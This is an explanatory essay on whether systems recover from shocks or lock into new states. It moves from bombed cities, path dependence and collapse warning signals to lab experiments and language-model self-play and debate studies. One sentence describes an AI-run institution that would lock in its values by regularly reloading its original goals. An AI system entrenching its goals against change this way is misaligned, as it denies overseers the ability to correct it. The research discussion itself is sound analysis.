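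For individual industries, however, one stable size scored only slightly better than two (−451 against −453), which corresponds to odds of very roughly seven to one. In the version with two, industries that lost at least 49% more than the national average settled about 35% below their old level. Davis and Weinstein rejected this version partly because it contradicts itself, since an industry only 35% down would be back above the boundary and should keep recovering. That is a good reason to reject the model, but the hardest-hit industries still seem to have been some way behind in 1969, though their recovery may just have been slow. The test also assumed that the boundary lies at the same percentage loss in every city and industry, so it could easily miss a few places where the boundary lies at a smaller loss.

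### Less complete recovery in Germany

Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm (2003), in *The Strategic Bombing of German Cities during World War II*, ran the same regression for Germany, where the larger cities had lost about 40% of their homes on average. For 79 West German cities, the coefficient was −0.42 by 1950 and −0.52 by 1963. The invented city would have recovered only to 0.84%.

Recovery looks stronger when measured by city population alone. In a 2002 version of the study, Brakman and colleagues counted 19 West German cities that had lost more than a quarter of their people, and 16 of them had regained their pre-war population before 1961. Millions of refugees had arrived from further east and enlarged the country's population, so a city could regain its old population and still have a smaller share of the total.

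Brakman and colleagues conclude that the effect of the bombing was temporary in West Germany, but their estimates leave room for doubt. They estimate that 42% of the shock had disappeared after the first four years and 52% by 1963. If recovery had continued at its initial rate, about 90% would have disappeared by then. Both estimates have wide margins of error, but recovery appears to have stalled about halfway, as we would expect if part of the loss was permanent.

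Later studies point the same way. *Looking for Multiple Equilibria when Geography Matters* (Bosker, Brakman and colleagues, 2005) found evidence of two stable states after allowing for the influence of neighbouring cities. *Mean Reversion of the German City System* (Nguyen, Brakman and colleagues, 2024) notes that a city might have declined for reasons unrelated to bombs, such as the end of coal mining, so it compares each bombed city with a weighted average of other places (the synthetic control method). A 2019 draft by Nguyen found a permanent effect on most of the 52 West German cities it covered.

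East German cities did not recover. The coefficient for 21 cities was 0.003 by 1964, and although the sample is small, it is enough to rule out anything close to a full return. Brakman and colleagues think the economic system was the likely reason. West Germany built 3.1 million homes between 1950 and 1961, almost three times as many per person as East Germany. The East German government favoured new industrial towns such as Eisenhüttenstadt over the old city centres.

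The zero therefore doesn't show that bombs pushed East German cities into another basin. The rule governing their growth had changed, so the state they would once have returned to may no longer have existed. Such a change can affect growth even without bombing. *The Costs of Remoteness* (Redding and Sturm, 2006) shows that West German cities close to the new border grew much more slowly after 1949 than other West German cities, because they had lost nearby markets. A shock regression requires a temporary shock, but the division of Germany lasted four decades.

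### Vietnam and Laos

Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The Long Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam*, compared 584 districts after the most intense bombing campaign in military history. American commanders might have chosen districts that were already poor or rich, which would distort a simple comparison. Miguel and Roland therefore used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the line between North and South Vietnam, to predict how heavily it was bombed. They found no robust adverse effect on poverty, consumption, infrastructure, literacy or population density by 2002.

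The comparison shows that heavily bombed districts caught up with the others, but not whether the war made the whole country poorer. If the war had lowered incomes equally everywhere, the comparison would show no effect.

Laos is a counterexample. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) reports that bombing hindered the country's growth and its shift away from farming, and Laos is still one of the world's poorest countries. Many of the cluster bombs American aircraft dropped there didn't explode and still make farming and building dangerous. Strictly, the shock hasn't ended, so we can't yet tell what the Laotian economy would return to.

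### Places that never went back

Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin's *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012) tests persistence by looking at towns that lost their original purpose. In the eastern United States, early traders had to unload their boats at rapids and carry the goods around them. Towns such as Richmond, Virginia, grew up at these portages, and some used the falling water to power mills. Railways and later technology made both advantages obsolete long ago. If current geography alone determined where people live, these towns would have shrunk towards the size of others along the same rivers. Bleakley and Lin found that they were still larger and that the gap wasn't narrowing. Leftover buildings and infrastructure didn't seem to explain the gap, which suggests that people and firms keep coming because other people and firms are already there.

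In *History and Industry Location* (2011), Redding, Sturm and Nikolaus Wolf studied Germany's main air hub, which was in Berlin before the war and moved to Frankfurt after the country's division left West Berlin surrounded by East Germany. Reunification in 1990 removed the reason for the move, but the hub stayed in Frankfurt. They estimated that Frankfurt was only slightly more profitable than the alternatives, and that the difference was small compared with the cost of building a new hub. A hub also becomes more useful with each route that airlines add, much like the technologies in Arthur's model. The study covers only one industry, but its evidence for two possible stable locations is unusually clear.

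Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch's *Resetting the Urban Network* (2018) compares Britain and France after the fall of the western Roman Empire. Town life in Britain practically ended, while many French towns shrank but survived. When towns grew again in the Middle Ages, French ones were much more likely than British ones to stand on Roman sites, and they still are. The Romans had chosen many of these sites for their access to roads. Medieval trade depended more on water transport, and Britain's new towns had better access to it than the French towns that had stayed on Roman sites.

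### Why some places return and others don't

The size and duration of the shocks explain part of the difference. Most Japanese refugees were away for a few years, and their former neighbours, employers and customers were coming back too. Berlin lost its air hub for over forty years, long enough for airlines to build up Frankfurt. Britain's Roman towns were empty or nearly so for generations. France suffered a smaller shock and kept its old town sites, as we would expect of a system with several attractors.

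Geography matters where it leaves few alternatives. Bombing doesn't change where harbours are, and mountainous Japan has only a few plains large enough for a great city. Germany, by contrast, had several cities that could have served as an air hub. The same country can therefore show convergence at one scale and lock-in at another. Davis and Weinstein suggest that Tokyo may have been destined to be a great city even if the character of its individual districts was not predetermined.

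Property rights probably also matter. Owners in Japan and West Germany generally kept their claims to bombed land, which gave them a reason to rebuild on the same plot and to expect their neighbours to do so. Nobody could enforce a Roman title deed in sixth-century Britain, and in East Germany the state largely decided what to build and where. However, East Germany changed its property law, housing policy and trade at about the same time, so the comparison can't show how much property rights contributed.

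Expectations may decide whether a place recovers from a shock. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a study of neighbourhoods in Hiroshima, finds that the destroyed centre regained its place within about five years. But the model fitted to the city's data also has an outcome in which the centre never recovers, because people expect others to stay away. If the model is right, the centre recovered partly because people expected it to. The shock regression can't distinguish this from a recovery that geography made inevitable, since both give a coefficient of −1.

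### Warning signs before a collapse

A shock regression requires a disaster that has already happened. Ecologists have proposed a way of judging how near a system is to a boundary from its ordinary small fluctuations. To see how it works, add a slowly worsening condition c to the two-attractor system:

dx/dt = x − x³ − c

When c is 0, the upper attractor is at 1 and the boundary is at 0. As c grows, the two move towards each other. At c = 0.38 the attractor is at 0.63 and the boundary at 0.52, so a push of only 0.11 would cross it. They meet and disappear at a tipping point, at about c = 0.385, and x falls to around −1.15.

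Recovery slows as the attractor and the boundary get closer together. The pull on x is zero at both, so when they are close it stays weak between them. A small deviation from an attractor at x shrinks at the rate k = 3x² − 1, which is 2 when c is 0 but only 0.19 when c is 0.38, so the same deviation takes about ten times as long to die away.

Researchers can detect this without disturbing the system themselves, because chance events disturb it all the time. If each disturbance fades slowly, successive observations resemble each other more and the effects of disturbances accumulate. Autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and its own earlier values, measures this resemblance. For observations one unit of time apart, it is e^(−k), which rises from 0.14 to 0.83 in this example. The variance, which measures how widely the values spread, is proportional to 1/k and rises about tenfold.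 These figures assume that the chance disturbances don't get stronger. If they do, perhaps because the weather becomes more erratic, variance can rise without any tipping point nearby, so researchers usually look for rises in both autocorrelation and variance.

*European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse* (Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan, 2016) examined the period after farming arrived, when population in much of Europe grew quickly and later fell sharply. It estimated population size from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, assuming that more people leave more remains. In seven of nine regions, two warning signals, autocorrelation and variance, both rose before the collapse. Simulations suggested that dating errors and the loss of older remains were unlikely to have produced the pattern.

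*Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2021) used better data. Tree rings in old timbers from the dry American Southwest often show the exact year in which builders cut them, so the team could track construction year by year. Pueblo societies went through several upheavals and abandoned a large part of the region in the late thirteenth century. The team found signs of slower recovery before these upheavals. Archaeologists have also found evidence of growing violence before them, which fits the idea that the societies had become fragile before drought or another shock hit.

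Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings had already identified a problem with this kind of evidence in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012). They simulated systems in which conditions never worsened, so there was no loss of stability to detect. A few of these systems collapsed anyway by chance. When they tested only those few, the usual statistics gave false alarms much more often than they should have. A system that collapses by chance has usually suffered a run of pushes in the same direction, which move its values steadily away from normal. This raises both autocorrelation and variance, as an approaching tipping point would.

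The objection applies to the Neolithic study, which also selected on the outcome because population had collapsed in all its regions. We need to know how often the same signs appear in societies that didn't collapse. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 societies are about to collapse and that the signs appear in seven-ninths of them, or about 39. If the signs also appear in 20% of the other 950, there will be 190 false alarms, and only 17% of societies with the signs will collapse. If the false alarm rate is 2%, 67% of them will. The Neolithic result is compatible with either rate.

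The Pueblo record is a little less vulnerable, since it includes calm decades as well as upheavals, but it covers only one region. A better test would fix the list of regions in advance and have someone calculate the signals without knowing which regions collapsed. Even a reliable signal would miss some disasters, because a large enough shock can push a healthy society over a distant boundary with no warning in its earlier fluctuations.

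### From cities to civilisations

Bombed cities recovered with a great deal of outside help. Tokyo could draw on workers and food from the Japanese countryside, a national government that still functioned, and technology from abroad. A civilisation that covers the whole world would have no such outside help. We can't infer from the regressions whether it would recover, because they compare each city with the rest of the country. In 1948, Japan's manufacturing output was barely a quarter of its 1938 level. If output had stayed that low forever while each city regained its old share, the coefficient would still have been −1.

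Timescale is the other difficulty. Davis and Weinstein also compared the population density of 39 Japanese regions over about 8,000 years, using the number of archaeological sites as a stand-in for population in the earliest periods. The correlation between the Stone Age pattern and the 1998 pattern was 0.53. Some regions have evidently suited hunter-gatherers, rice farmers and factory workers alike, which is impressive evidence that geography affects where people live. But a correlation of 0.53 accounts for only 28% of the variation, so most of the modern pattern came from something else. The population also became more concentrated, with the share living in the five largest regions rising from 18% in 1872 to 41% in 1998.

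Davis and Weinstein acknowledge that cities could recover fully from bombing and still drift without limit over thousands of years, if some shocks fade and other, much smaller ones are permanent. Suppose a city's share also changes permanently each year by a random amount, typically about 1%. These changes partly cancel out, so after 15 years they typically add up to only about 4%, which would be hard to detect in a study of bombed cities. After 10,000 years, they would typically have multiplied or divided the city's share by 2.7. A political order could likewise recover from every war and coup within a generation and still slowly become a different one.

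## Experiments that rerun the same process with people

Each city was bombed and rebuilt under one set of events, so nobody can count how often Hiroshima would have recovered if the same events were repeated. In an experiment, researchers can run the same process many times, with similar people and identical rules, and keep the runs separate. They can then check which runs settle, since some never do, and whether those runs reach the same state, as convergence implies, or different states, as lock-in implies.

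### Eight copies of a music market

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people, mostly under 25, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors rated each song they played and could then download it for free. The researchers ran two experiments. In each, the site randomly assigned 20% of visitors to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs, and 10% to each of eight "worlds". Visitors to a world also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and each world had about 700 visitors.

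A song's success was its share of all the downloads in its world. The team measured inequality between songs with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share and close to 1 if one song has nearly everything. Their measure of unpredictability for song i was

u_i = the average of |m_ij − m_ik| over all 28 pairs of worlds j and k

where m_ij is the song's share in world j. They averaged this over the 48 songs. Two groups of 700 people will differ a little by luck even if nobody influences anybody, so the team also split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and compared the halves.

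In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and it was also less predictable. Both effects were stronger in the experiment that listed songs in order of popularity than in the one that scattered them over a grid. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of the song "Lockdown", which ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

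*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data and found that popularity affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. That may be why quality still affected the results, since people who tried a bad song because it was popular were less likely to download it than a good one.

It is less clear that each world had settled. Both measures were fairly stable by the end, and Salganik and colleagues inferred that more visitors probably wouldn't have changed the results much. But both are averages, which would stay the same if two songs swapped places. Each new download also changes a song's share of all downloads so far by less as the total grows. The 11th download in a world can raise a song's share by about 9 percentage points, but the 801st can raise it by only about a tenth of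 a point. Shares would therefore fluctuate less over time even if nothing pulled them back after a disturbance, which would be persistence without an attractor.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts added the missing disturbance, with 12,207 participants. Once the songs had built up real download counts, they inverted the ranking in some worlds, giving the least popular song the count of the most popular one, and so on through the list. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered, so the market as a whole didn't stay inverted. People in the inverted worlds also downloaded fewer songs.

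The other songs may have been locked in or just recovering slowly. Arnout van de Rijt, in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, describes how a better option can recover from a small minority if enough people resist the crowd, because each of them gives others a reason to follow. Whether it recovers, and how fast, depends on how the rest copy. Suppose A is the better of two options but has only 10 of the first 100 choices, and 10% of people judge for themselves and always choose A. If everyone else picks each option with a probability equal to its share so far, A's share rises towards 100%, but on average it reaches only 29% after 1,000 choices and doesn't pass 50% until about 36,000. If they instead pick the current leader, A stays at 10% forever. It would be hard to tell these two cases apart in an experiment with 700 people per world.

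Lev Muchnik and colleagues tried a much smaller push on a real website. As *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes, they assigned more than 100,000 comments to receive a false positive first vote, a false negative one, or no false vote. Comments with a false positive vote then attracted more positive votes. Comments with a false negative vote attracted more votes of both kinds and ended up about level with the untouched ones, so the system recovered from the negative push but not from the equal positive one.

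### Groups choosing between two platforms

Keyboards and trading sites, unlike songs, become more useful as more people use them. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) tested whether groups would stay with an inferior platform that had a head start. They put 80 volunteers into groups of four, each with two people of one type and two of another, much like buyers and sellers. Each market lasted 15 rounds. Only one platform, usually the inferior one, was open for the first five rounds, and everybody chose freely between the two in the other ten.

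*More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) quotes their finding that volunteers in sixty markets "never got stuck on the inferior platform". Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), reports that every market converged on the better platform. When that platform charged a higher fee, its share grew more slowly but still reached 90% after four rounds.

If the sixty markets were independent, the chance of getting stuck would be below about 5%, with 95% confidence. But each volunteer took part in three markets and could carry over what they had learned. Counting only twenty independent markets raises the upper limit to 14%.

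The payoffs help to explain why the groups left the inferior platform. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, reran the experiment with the original software and printed the tables that the volunteers saw. In one version, everyone earned 7 points a round, after fees, if all four used the inferior platform, and 9 if all four used the better one. Somebody who left the inferior platform alone earned 1. But if one person of each type left in the same round, those two still earned 7 each, so a group could start switching without the people who moved first losing points.

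With two people of each type, each experimenting in 10% of rounds, the chance that at least one of each type experiments in the same round is 3.6%, or 31% over ten rounds. With 500 of each type, the chance that half of each experiment in the same round is practically zero. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had already found a large effect of group size in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Their volunteers picked numbers from 1 to 7 and earned the most if everyone picked 7, but anyone who picked more than the group's lowest number earned less than they would have by matching it. In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest pick soon fell to 1 and stayed there, while most pairs who played together repeatedly settled on 7.

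Bozzo (2009) objects that Hossain and Morgan didn't test Arthur's mechanism, because the experiment's payoffs didn't grow with past adoptions and the same four people chose in every round, so there was no random order of arrival. This is mostly right, but his claim that the game has only one equilibrium is wrong. When the whole group is on the inferior platform, no member gains by leaving alone. The volunteers could also change platform without penalty, whereas a typist has to retrain to use a new keyboard. In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey model players who are less likely to leave their platform when switching costs are high.

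Heggedal and Helland then showed how fragile the result was. They changed one number in each payoff table, so that a person on the inferior platform with both people of the other type, but no one else of their own type, earned 19 points instead of the 8 in the version above. No group can remain in that position if its members respond sensibly, because the fourth person earns 1 point and would get 7 by joining the other three. Yet the better platform's average share stayed below 30% over the last ten rounds. They found that people tended to repeat choices that had earned them many points before, and that they kept returning to the inferior platform because they occasionally earned 19 points there.

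The groups didn't lock in to the inferior platform, either. In the last set of markets, people switched platforms from one round to the next in 27% of their choices, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Giving the inferior platform a head start lowered the chance that people chose the better one by about 11 percentage points, and by about 9 under the original payoffs, though the second estimate is less certain. In *Competing Matchmakers*, Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) again found that markets tipped to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed in quality, but Heggedal and Helland point out that under one set of payoffs in that study, the more efficient platform's share stayed around 50% to 60%.

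### Chains of learners

The platform groups kept the same members throughout, but a society gradually replaces all its members and has to teach the new ones. In iterated learning, one person learns something from examples, then produces the examples the next person learns from. Researchers first used the idea to study language, but it applies to any custom or belief that people learn from others.

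Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved where such chains lead under certain assumptions. Each learner begins with the same prior P(h), the probability they give to each hypothesis h before seeing any examples. After seeing examples d, they update it by Bayes' theorem:

P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / P(d)

They then adopt one hypothesis at random, with these updated probabilities, and use it to produce examples for the next learner. The heart of the proof is to suppose that the current learner's hypothesis already follows the prior. The examples they produce then have probability P(d), and the probability that the next learner adopts h is

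Σ_d P(h|d) P(d) = Σ_d P(d|h) P(h) = P(h)

The last step works because the probabilities of all possible examples under h add up to 1. So once a chain follows the prior, it continues to. The chain also approaches the prior from any starting point, as long as every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't cycle with a fixed period. This is a standard theorem about Markov chains, which are processes in which each step depends only on the one before. Intuitively, the first learner's examples lose their influence because they enter the chain only once, while the prior affects every generation.

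Suppose each learner in a chain has a prior of 80% for belief A over belief B, and hears one statement that matches the previous learner's belief 90% of the time. If the first learner believes B, the chance that a later learner believes A is 37% after one generation, 57% after two and 77% after five, approaching 80%. Across many chains, the mixture of beliefs converges on that level whatever the first learners believed. Each chain still keeps switching between the two beliefs, with a 9% chance per generation of moving from A to B and a 37% chance of moving from B to A.

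Unless copying is perfect, how accurately people pass on a belief affects how quickly a chain of learners settles, but not the state it settles into. With statements that are 90% accurate, the influence of the first learner halves about once a generation. At 99% accuracy, halving takes 11 generations, or roughly 300 years for human families. With perfect copying, the proof no longer applies, because each belief becomes what Griffiths and Kalish call a sink, which a chain enters and never leaves. Two chains that start with different beliefs then differ forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an AI-run institution that would try to create a sink by regularly reloading its original goals.

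The result changes if learners always adopt the most probable hypothesis instead of choosing at random. In the example, anyone who hears a statement for B adopts B, because its updated probability is 69%. Learners therefore copy whatever they hear, including errors, and A's long-run share is 50%, as if the prior didn't matter. If the prior for A is 95%, a single statement for B no longer persuades anyone, so every learner adopts A. The share jumps from 50% to 100% as the prior passes 90%. It also depends on the amount of evidence. With the 95% prior and two statements per learner, A's share is 95%. A weak bias that everyone shares can therefore have no effect on a culture or determine it completely, depending on how people choose between hypotheses.

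Kalish and two colleagues tested the prediction with 288 psychology students. Each student saw 50 horizontal bars, learned the height of the vertical bar paired with each, and then took a test without feedback. Each student's test answers were then used to teach the next student. There were 32 chains of nine students, eight for each of four starting patterns: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve and random pairs. Earlier experiments had shown that people find rising lines easiest to learn.

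Of the 32 chains, 28 ended with a rising line. Eight of these had started with one and kept it, and the other 20 came from the 24 chains that started with other patterns, often reaching a rising line within a few generations. Three chains ended with a falling line and one hadn't settled. Because the chains started from such different patterns, this is better evidence of convergence than reruns from a single start. Nine generations are too few to tell whether the three chains with falling lines had reached a second stable outcome or would have switched later, as the theorem would predict if students give falling lines a small prior probability.

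Chains can also converge on the form of a custom while differing in its content. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, report that unstructured languages become compositional, with the meaning of a phrase built from the meanings of its parts, when each learner gets only limited examples. In a 2008 experiment by Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Smith, volunteers passed on nonsense names for coloured, moving shapes. When the experimenters removed duplicate names between generations, the names tended to develop recurring parts for features such as colour and movement, but these parts varied between chains.

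In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested how long a false tradition would last. A still point of light in a dark room seems to move, and people judging alone usually say it moves about four inches. Jacobs and Campbell planted accomplices who said about 16 inches, then replaced the group's members one at a time. After the last accomplice left, the newcomers' estimates stayed above the usual level for four or five generations, then returned to it. Ecologists who require only one complete turnover might have called this tradition stable when it was already fading.

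### Rules that people can change

Laboratory volunteers mostly accept the rules they are given. Heggedal and Helland didn't let them talk, so they couldn't agree to move together, let alone pay the first person to move or vote to close a platform. People in real institutions can do all of this, so they may escape a state that would trap a laboratory group. But a government can prevent escape by banning a rival or jailing the people who organise the move. None of the experiments above gave anyone both power over the rules and an interest in preserving them.

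In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had 84 volunteers choose between two communities, each with a common fund, in each of 30 rounds. Only one community let members pay to punish others for contributing too little. About a third of the volunteers chose that community at first, and over 90% did by the end. This is encouraging evidence that people can converge on an institution that works, but the experimenters guaranteed everyone's right to leave, and a lasting dictatorship would probably abolish that right.

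Griffiths and Kalish's theorem also leaves out most of what institutions do. A child has many teachers and can check some beliefs against the world. In the two-belief example, suppose B is true and half of all learners get their statement from the world, with the same 90% accuracy, instead of from the previous learner. A's long-run share then falls from 80% to 51%. Institutions can also change the prior itself by influencing who the next learners are, as when a ruling party promotes only believers or runs every school from the age of five. If the prior comes to depend on what the party taught before, two societies with different histories could end up with different beliefs, even if every learner reasons exactly as the theorem assumes.

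## Experiments with AI models in loops and groups

Researchers can restart a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, from the same state hundreds of times. They can't do this with human volunteers, who remember earlier rounds of an experiment. They can also connect the model to a copy of itself and count how many runs reach each end point. They often call these end points attractors, but few of their experiments check whether a run returns to its end point after being disturbed.

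### Conversations that end in "spiritual bliss"

The best-known case comes from the system card, or technical report, that Anthropic published for its new model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its researchers let two copies of the model talk to each other without giving them a task, an arrangement known as self-play, and analysed 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long.

The copies usually began by discussing consciousness, then thanked each other at length, and finished with mystical phrases and emoji. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji, about nine-tenths of all the spirals in the 200 conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that over 90% of self-play conversations took this course. Anthropic named the pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training. In Asterisk's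 *Claude Finds God*, a researcher who ran such experiments recalls that the conversations differed in flavour and exact endpoint, but basically all followed the same route.

Ko and Geiping mention a possible explanation from the writer Scott Alexander, that each copy reflects its partner's positive tendencies back in a slightly stronger form. If each message were 10% more rapturous than the last, the tone would be about twice as strong after seven turns and about 17 times as strong after 30, so a short test could miss the pattern.

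Other Anthropic results suggest a wide basin of attraction. In automated safety tests, where Claude had a specific task or role, about 13% of the conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. One began with detailed plans for a hidden criminal network and ended with Zen phrases about a gateless gate. A conversation that reaches the state from such a different starting point is better evidence of an attractor than 200 conversations that all began with two copies greeting each other. However, about 87% of the test conversations did not reach it within 50 turns.

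We can't tell from a 30-turn transcript whether the state would last. A direct test would be to insert an ordinary question about tax once the copies were exchanging spiral emoji, and see whether the conversation returned to that state. When Anthropic let Claude end conversations, it ended those with itself at turn 7 on average, so many probably stopped well before the emoji appeared. Conversations may reach this state only when neither copy can end them.

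Anthropic repeated the two-copy test on later models, up to Claude Fable 5.1. Korpman (2026), in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 showed spiritual behaviour in only 5% of these conversations. When Korpman had a single copy talk to itself, the figure was 98%. Anyone relying on the two-copy test would have concluded that the attractor had almost disappeared, but it had only become hard to reach from one kind of starting point.

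The monologue figure then fell to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Opus 4.8, though Korpman could still raise it with other set-ups, such as offering the model a menu of topics. Because these are different models from Opus 4, the decline shows that a developer can change or remove an end state, intentionally or not, by changing the model. It is not evidence of how stable the state was within Opus 4.

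### Sentences that alternate

Language models can also settle into a cycle when asked to reword a sentence, then reword the result, and so on. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, which found that the wording settles into a stable two-step cycle. For instance, "They postponed the meeting" might become "They put off the meeting" and then change back, repeatedly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how models predict text, in which a pattern that has already appeared becomes more likely to appear again.

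An observer who looked at only every second version would see the same sentence each time and conclude that the text had stopped changing. The cycle also depends on the instruction. Ko and Geiping describe a follow-up by Tacheny, who asked for negations as well as paraphrases and found that the wording of the prompt strongly influenced whether the text settled or kept wandering.

### Debates between different models

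Ko and Geiping tested whether models in general have characteristic end points in conversation. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including the death penalty, school uniforms and zoos. Each debate opened with a neutral remark, then one side argued for a proposal and the other against it. Eight models debated copies of themselves (Claude Opus for only ten turns, to save money), and seven debated other models.

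To compare the replies, Ko and Geiping used a program that converts each one into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. The embedding represents the reply as a point in a 384-dimensional space, close to replies with similar meanings. The researchers subtracted the average embedding for each topic so that they could compare a debate about zoos with one about taxes. They treated a model's final reply as its end point.

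In self-play, the models' replies started close together, but over the 20 turns each model's replies moved towards a different region. Each model follows a different rule, so this doesn't show that one system has several attractors. Testing that requires comparing runs of the same model. Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with three different random seeds, and in another test they replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones. In both cases the models ended in comparable regions, which is reasonable evidence that the regions come from the models rather than the debate format.

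Their main measure of how distinct the regions are is the basin separation score,

S = D/W

where W is the average squared distance of a model's end points from their own centre. D is the average squared distance between one of its end points and one belonging to the nearest other model. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 to mean that a model's region is separate from its neighbours.

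That threshold is too low, because the score, S, can't fall below 1. D always equals W plus the average squared distance of the other model's end points from the first model's centre, so S is 1 plus a number that can't be negative. If two models' end points had the same distribution, D would be 2W and S would be 2. For four of the eight models, S was less than 2, so the nearest other model's end points were closer to that model's centre, on average, than its own were.

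| Model | Basin separation score | Final spread across topics ÷ initial spread | Partnerward pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.357 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.49 | 0.266 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 | 0.442 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 2.59 | not measured |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 | 0.665 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 | 0.517 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 | 0.588 |

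The scores don't show that all eight models have separate basins, but two models can be distinguishable even when the score is low. Gemini Flash's end points form a tight cluster, which is the nearest one for each of the other seven models, so the low scores mostly reflect a small cluster lying within the range of a large one. Two broad clusters can also score low while differing clearly along a few of the 384 dimensions.

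The spread across topics is a more direct test of whether a model's debates converge. If all the debates were heading for the same end state, the end points for different topics should move closer together. They did for three models but moved further apart for the other five. Ko and Geiping accordingly describe the end states as broad regions rather than single points. For the five models whose end points moved apart, though, the debates had not begun to converge within the region when they ended.

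### How far a partner moves a model

Mixed debates show what happens when two models with different tendencies talk to each other. Ko and Geiping measured whether the two ended up closer together with a quantity they call contraction:

C = 1 − (distance between final replies in the mixed debate) / (distance between final replies in separate self-play debates)

Pairs of models ended an average of 23.6% closer together after debating each other than after self-play, so two models that ended 1 unit apart in self-play would typically end about 0.76 apart. The reduction ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash, which finished slightly further apart.

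Some contraction would probably occur even if neither model had an attractor, because the two sides of a mixed debate respond to the same arguments and examples, while the self-play replies come from two separate conversations. To test this, one could compare one model's final reply in a mixed debate with its partner's final reply in a different run of the same debate. If those replies were still closer than the self-play replies, the shared conversation couldn't fully explain the contraction.

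Partnerward pull measures which model moved. Let s_A and s_B be the self-play end points of models A and B on some topic, and let m be A's end point after debating B. The pull on A is

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

This is how far A moved along the straight line towards B's end point, as a fraction of the whole distance. Claude Haiku had the lowest average, 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.665. GPT-4.1 nano had only one partner, GPT-4o mini, so its average may reflect that pairing as much as the model itself.

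Random variation also produces a positive pull. If two models ignored each other completely and their end points varied at random around the same mean, a new run of model A would tend to land near that mean. The mean lies, on average, midway between the two self-play end points, so α would be about 0.5. Real models differ, which reduces this effect, but we can't attribute all of a pull of 0.5 to influence.

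Comparisons between models are safer. Claude Haiku probably resists influence better than most of the others, although its advantage over Qwen 3.5 was too small to distinguish from chance. Haiku's end points varied about four times as much across topics as Gemini Flash's, so if the pull were mostly luck, we would expect the pull on Haiku to be larger, but it was only half as large. The content of the debates also supports this. Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did this more than they had in self-play.

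Models also moved away from the line between the two self-play end points, by an average of 0.82 times the distance between those points. Ko and Geiping found that ordinary variation between topics would produce 0.75, which is enough to explain most of this movement.

### Whether the last turn is an end state

If researchers stop a debate after twenty replies, the last reply may not be where the debate would have settled. To show that a conversation has settled, they would need to show that the replies were changing less as it went on. Suppose a model's replies moved 0.8 units in the first ten turns and 0.2 in the next ten. If the movement continued to shrink fourfold every ten turns, only about 0.07 units would remain, and the twentieth reply would be a good estimate of the end state. If the replies had instead moved 0.5 units in each half, researchers could infer little from the twentieth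 reply about where the conversation was going.

The debates became more agreeable over their 20 turns. Another model scored how much each reply agreed with the previous one, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last three, even though most of the models had instructions to disagree. Stated opinions didn't always converge, however. Grok kept an extreme position throughout while its replies became more similar to its opponent's, so the replies in a debate can settle into a common pattern even when the models still hold different positions.

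The different partner was there from the first turn to the last, so this wasn't a perturbation test like Ko and Geiping's. The partner changed the rule governing the conversation, much as the division of Germany did for cities near the new border. A model that reaches a new state under constant influence might return to its old one as soon as the influence stops.

Ko and Geiping's method could easily provide the missing test. Two copies of Claude Haiku could debate for 20 turns, another model could replace one of them for five, and the original pair could then continue for 20 more. Running the same conversation without the interruption would show how it ends when left alone. Varying the length of the interruption would show how long it can last without changing the end state.

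The test would also help show whether a model has more than one basin. Ko and Geiping cite work by Bricknell in which conversations with DeepSeek-V3 ended in distinct clusters, and the opening conversation predicted which one. We would expect this from a system with several attractors. It would be stronger evidence if a large enough push moved a conversation permanently from one cluster to another.

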